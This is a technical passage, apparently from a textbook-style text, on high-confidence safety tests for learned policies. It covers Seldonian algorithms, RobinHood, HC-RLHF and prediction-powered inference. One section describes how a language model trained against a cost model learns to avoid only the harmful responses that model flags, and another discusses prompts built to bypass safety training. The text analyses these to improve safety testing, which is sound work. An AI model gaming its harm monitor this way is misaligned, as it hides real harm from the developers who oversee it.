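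Larger confidence widths can correct for this, as in tightened policy sets. With 1,000 labels and a 5% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound 0.039 above the estimate for a single policy, or 0.062 if the bound must hold for all 100 policies at once. But nobody can list all the policies that training a neural network might produce, and a width that covered them all would usually be too large to be useful. With fresh data, the learner needs a width only for the policy it has chosen.

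### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if the policy π̂ it returns satisfies

P(c(π̂) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses δ and the probability is over the random data. Their standard procedure has four steps:

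1. Split the data into a selection set and a test set. In one of their algorithms, the test set gets 80% of the data.
2. Use the selection set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated reward among those likely to pass the test. To predict this, the learner uses the size of the test set and doubles the confidence width, because the selection effect makes candidates look safer than they are.
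3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost from the test set alone.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The learner fixes the candidate before using the test set, so the ordinary bound for a single policy applies, however many policies it compared earlier. An infeasible candidate passes only if the bound falls below the candidate's true cost, which happens with probability at most δ.

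For m test labels between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound ĉ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a candidate passes only if its estimated cost is at most 0.061. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound, ĉ + tσ̂/√m, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the labels and t is about 1.65. A candidate then passes with an estimated cost of up to 0.085. A policy with a true cost of 0.12 would get an estimate that low in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests.

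The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. A policy with a true cost of almost exactly 0.10 would pass about 6% of the time instead of 5%. For rare harms the error can be much larger. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the true cost is 0.002. With 1,000 labels, there is a 13.5% chance of seeing no injuries. In that case σ̂ and the bound are both zero, and the policy passes. An exact binomial calculation avoids this, but it requires about 3,000 labels without an injury.

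Thomas and colleagues call methods with such approximations quasi-Seldonian and defend them as a practical compromise. In a simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an infeasible policy, not what share of the returned policies are infeasible. If 100 teams each test a policy that costs slightly more than the limit at the 5% level, about five will pass, and all of those will be infeasible.

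Thomas and colleagues also tested the framework on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting whether each would have a high grade average under five definitions of fairness between men and women. Their algorithms reliably met all five, whereas two existing fairness methods each violated at least one. In 200 simulated trials of type 1 diabetes treatment, a related algorithm adjusted insulin doses and never made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learner often did, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar.

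### Testing with old records

The test is harder if the data come from an older policy. The learner then has to estimate what would have happened under a policy that nobody used, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) points out.

Suppose a hospital gave the bold treatment to a random 10% of patients. To estimate the average cost of giving it to everyone, the learner can multiply those patients' costs by 10, count the other patients as zero, and average over all patients. This method, importance weighting, is unbiased, but the weighted costs range from 0 to 10. Hoeffding's width is therefore ten times as large, and the test needs 100 times as many records for the same precision. In tasks with several steps, the weights for each step multiply. If the old policy took each of the new policy's actions half the time, a ten-step episode can have a weight of 1,024.

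Le and colleagues instead train a model to predict each action's future cost. They repeatedly fit it to the recorded cost plus its own prediction for the new policy's next action. Such predictions vary much less than weighted averages but can be biased. The algorithm also estimates costs from the same records it used to choose the policies, so the estimates are subject to the selection effect unless their error bound covers every policy it could have chosen.

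Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, apply the Seldonian approach to stored records of single decisions. Their algorithm, RobinHood, accepts several fairness requirements at once, including ones that users define themselves. They prove that the probability of it returning an unfair policy is no higher than a level the user chooses. They tested it on a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study, and on loan approval and criminal reoffending data. It found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms.

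*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's candidate search is hard to use on large datasets with many variables because it treats the objective as a black box. This limitation doesn't affect the test's guarantee, which holds for any candidate chosen without the test data, including a neural network trained by gradient steps.

### High-confidence Safe RLHF

A language-model developer doesn't need old records to test a new model, because the model can generate new responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this to add a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model with a Lagrange multiplier under a tightened limit:

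average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The factor K is four times the t-test width for a training batch plus twice the width for the final test, which is meant to make the language model likely to pass that test. The developer then generates responses to held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model, and accepts the language model only if the t-test's upper bound on cost is within the limit.

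The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with human comparisons from BeaverTails. To measure how often the constraint failed, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 final models broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% guarantee. But every candidate passed the test and was within the limit, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

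In another experiment, they trained Llama on 72,000 examples, held out 4,000 for the test, and tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. In a single run at each limit, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, HC-RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts were more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a gap barely larger than chance could plausibly explain. They were more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

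The theorem assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues had warned against calling a method Seldonian based on such an assumption, though with 4,000 test prompts the error is probably small. The printed algorithm also compares the bound with zero whatever the limit τ is, so it supports the stated guarantee only if τ = 0 or the developer first subtracts τ from the scores.

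A more serious problem is that a limit of zero in HC-RLHF doesn't correspond to any human judgement about which responses are harmful. This is because the cost model learns only from comparisons, without the labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The held-out test corrects for chance in the choice of prompts and responses, but not for mistakes in the cost model. Suppose the cost is the share of harmful responses, and the cost model misses a fifth of them but never flags a harmless one. A measured cost of 0.10 then means a true cost of 0.10/0.8 = 0.125, however many responses the developer tests.

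More test data can even make the result worse. A language model has a measured cost of 0.095 but a true cost of about 0.119, which is over the limit of 0.10. With 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound is 0.110, so the model fails the test. With 10,000 prompts, the bound drops to just under 0.10, so the model passes.

If the developer knows the cost model's error rates, the correction is simple. Let s be the share of harmful responses it flags and f the share of harmless ones. Then

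true cost = (measured cost − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, a measured cost of 0.10 means a true cost of about 0.067, so the error can also make a safe model look unsafe.

These rates can change during training, because a language model trained against the cost model learns to avoid only the responses that the cost model flags. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, where the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, but they don't measure it for their cost model. The table shows how the problem could arise if training removes 90% of the harmful responses that the cost model detects and none of the ones it misses.

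| Per 10,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detected | 800 | 80 |
| Harmful and missed | 200 | 200 |
| Measured cost | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| True cost | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| Share of harmful responses missed | 20% | 71% |

Training makes the language model safer here, but the true cost falls by 72%, not 90%. A developer who still assumed that the cost model missed a fifth of harmful responses would estimate the final cost at 0.01, about a third of its true value. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same cost model scores the responses.

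The most direct remedy is to have people label a fresh sample of the final model's responses, since labels collected before training don't show what the cost model misses in responses produced afterwards. To save effort, the developer can score a very large sample with the cost model and have people label a small random part of it. The developer then takes the average difference between the human labels and the scores on that part, and adds it to the average score for the whole sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The resulting estimate is unbiased relative to the human labels even if the cost model is poor.

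How much human labeling the cost model saves depends on how often it disagrees with people. If the true cost is 0.125 and the model misses a fifth of harmful responses, 1,000 human labels combined with the model give about the same precision as 4,500 labels alone. After the training shown in the table, 1,000 labels with the model give only the precision of about 1,400 alone, because the model misses most of the remaining harm.

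Human labels have errors too. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed about safety, and people can miss a subtle security flaw in code or a false medical claim. If everyone misses the same harms, more labels won't reveal them. The chosen measure may also leave something out. A test can show that a policy meets a definition of fairness, but not that the definition is right. In the NeurIPS reviews of the RobinHood paper, one reviewer objected to calling its solutions "fair" when the method only ensures that a policy meets certain statistical requirements.

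### When use differs from the test

Even with a perfect measure of cost, a test result applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose a language model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of prompts designed to bypass its safety training. If 1% of the test prompts are designed to bypass safety training, the cost is 0.006, within a limit of 0.01. If 10% of the prompts in use are, the same model's cost is 0.051. A larger test sample with the original mix of prompts would only have made the estimate of 0.006 more precise.

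Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. In the 2026 paper on LARA, Chittepu and colleagues give a similar warning about the prompts used to calculate LARA's multiplier, and suggest bootstrapping, or resampling the data, as a rule-of-thumb safeguard. But resampling can't produce kinds of prompts that are missing from the original set.

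A developer can allow for the shift if its size has a known bound. If costs are never negative and no kind of prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the cost in use is at most k times the cost in the test, so it is enough to test against τ/k. In the example, k is about 10, so the limit for the test would be 0.001, and the model would fail. This method doesn't work for Safe RLHF's scores, which can be negative, or for new kinds of prompts, for which no k is large enough. The developer can add new kinds of prompts to the test as users invent them, but must test again after each addition.

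### Repeated tests and refusals

Repeated testing can bring back the selection effect. If a developer tests k candidates, each with an error probability of δ, the chance that at least one infeasible candidate passes can be as high as kδ. With 20 tests at 5% each, kδ is 100%, so the tests together guarantee nothing.

Dividing a 5% error probability equally among 20 tests leaves 0.25% for each, and with Hoeffding's inequality this only doubles the data needed for the same width. The developer can even use the same test set each time if all anyone learns from a failed test is that the candidate failed. The next candidate then can't depend on any other detail of the test data, so the whole sequence of candidates is in effect fixed in advance. If the developer sees the estimated costs or reads the harmful responses, this argument no longer holds and the next test needs fresh data. Thomas and colleagues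 leave to future work how to reuse test data more freely and how to keep the total error probability at δ over an unlimited number of runs.

Refusals are harder to avoid. A policy with a true cost of 0.09 is feasible under a limit of 0.10, but it needs about 9,000 test labels with the t-test, or 29,000 with Hoeffding's inequality, to have a 95% chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues argue that a lack of data does not justify using a method without a guarantee. A refusal can also be informative, because the user may have set requirements that no policy can meet together.

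Whether a refusal is safe depends on what is used instead. The theory counts "no solution found" as meeting the limit, which is reasonable if a hospital goes back to a treatment with a known, acceptable injury rate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues suggest going back to the base model, but their procedure never tests that model. If the base model were as harmful as Alpaca-7B, rejecting a safer model that narrowly failed the test would leave users with a more harmful one. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit problems where "no solution found" is unacceptable.
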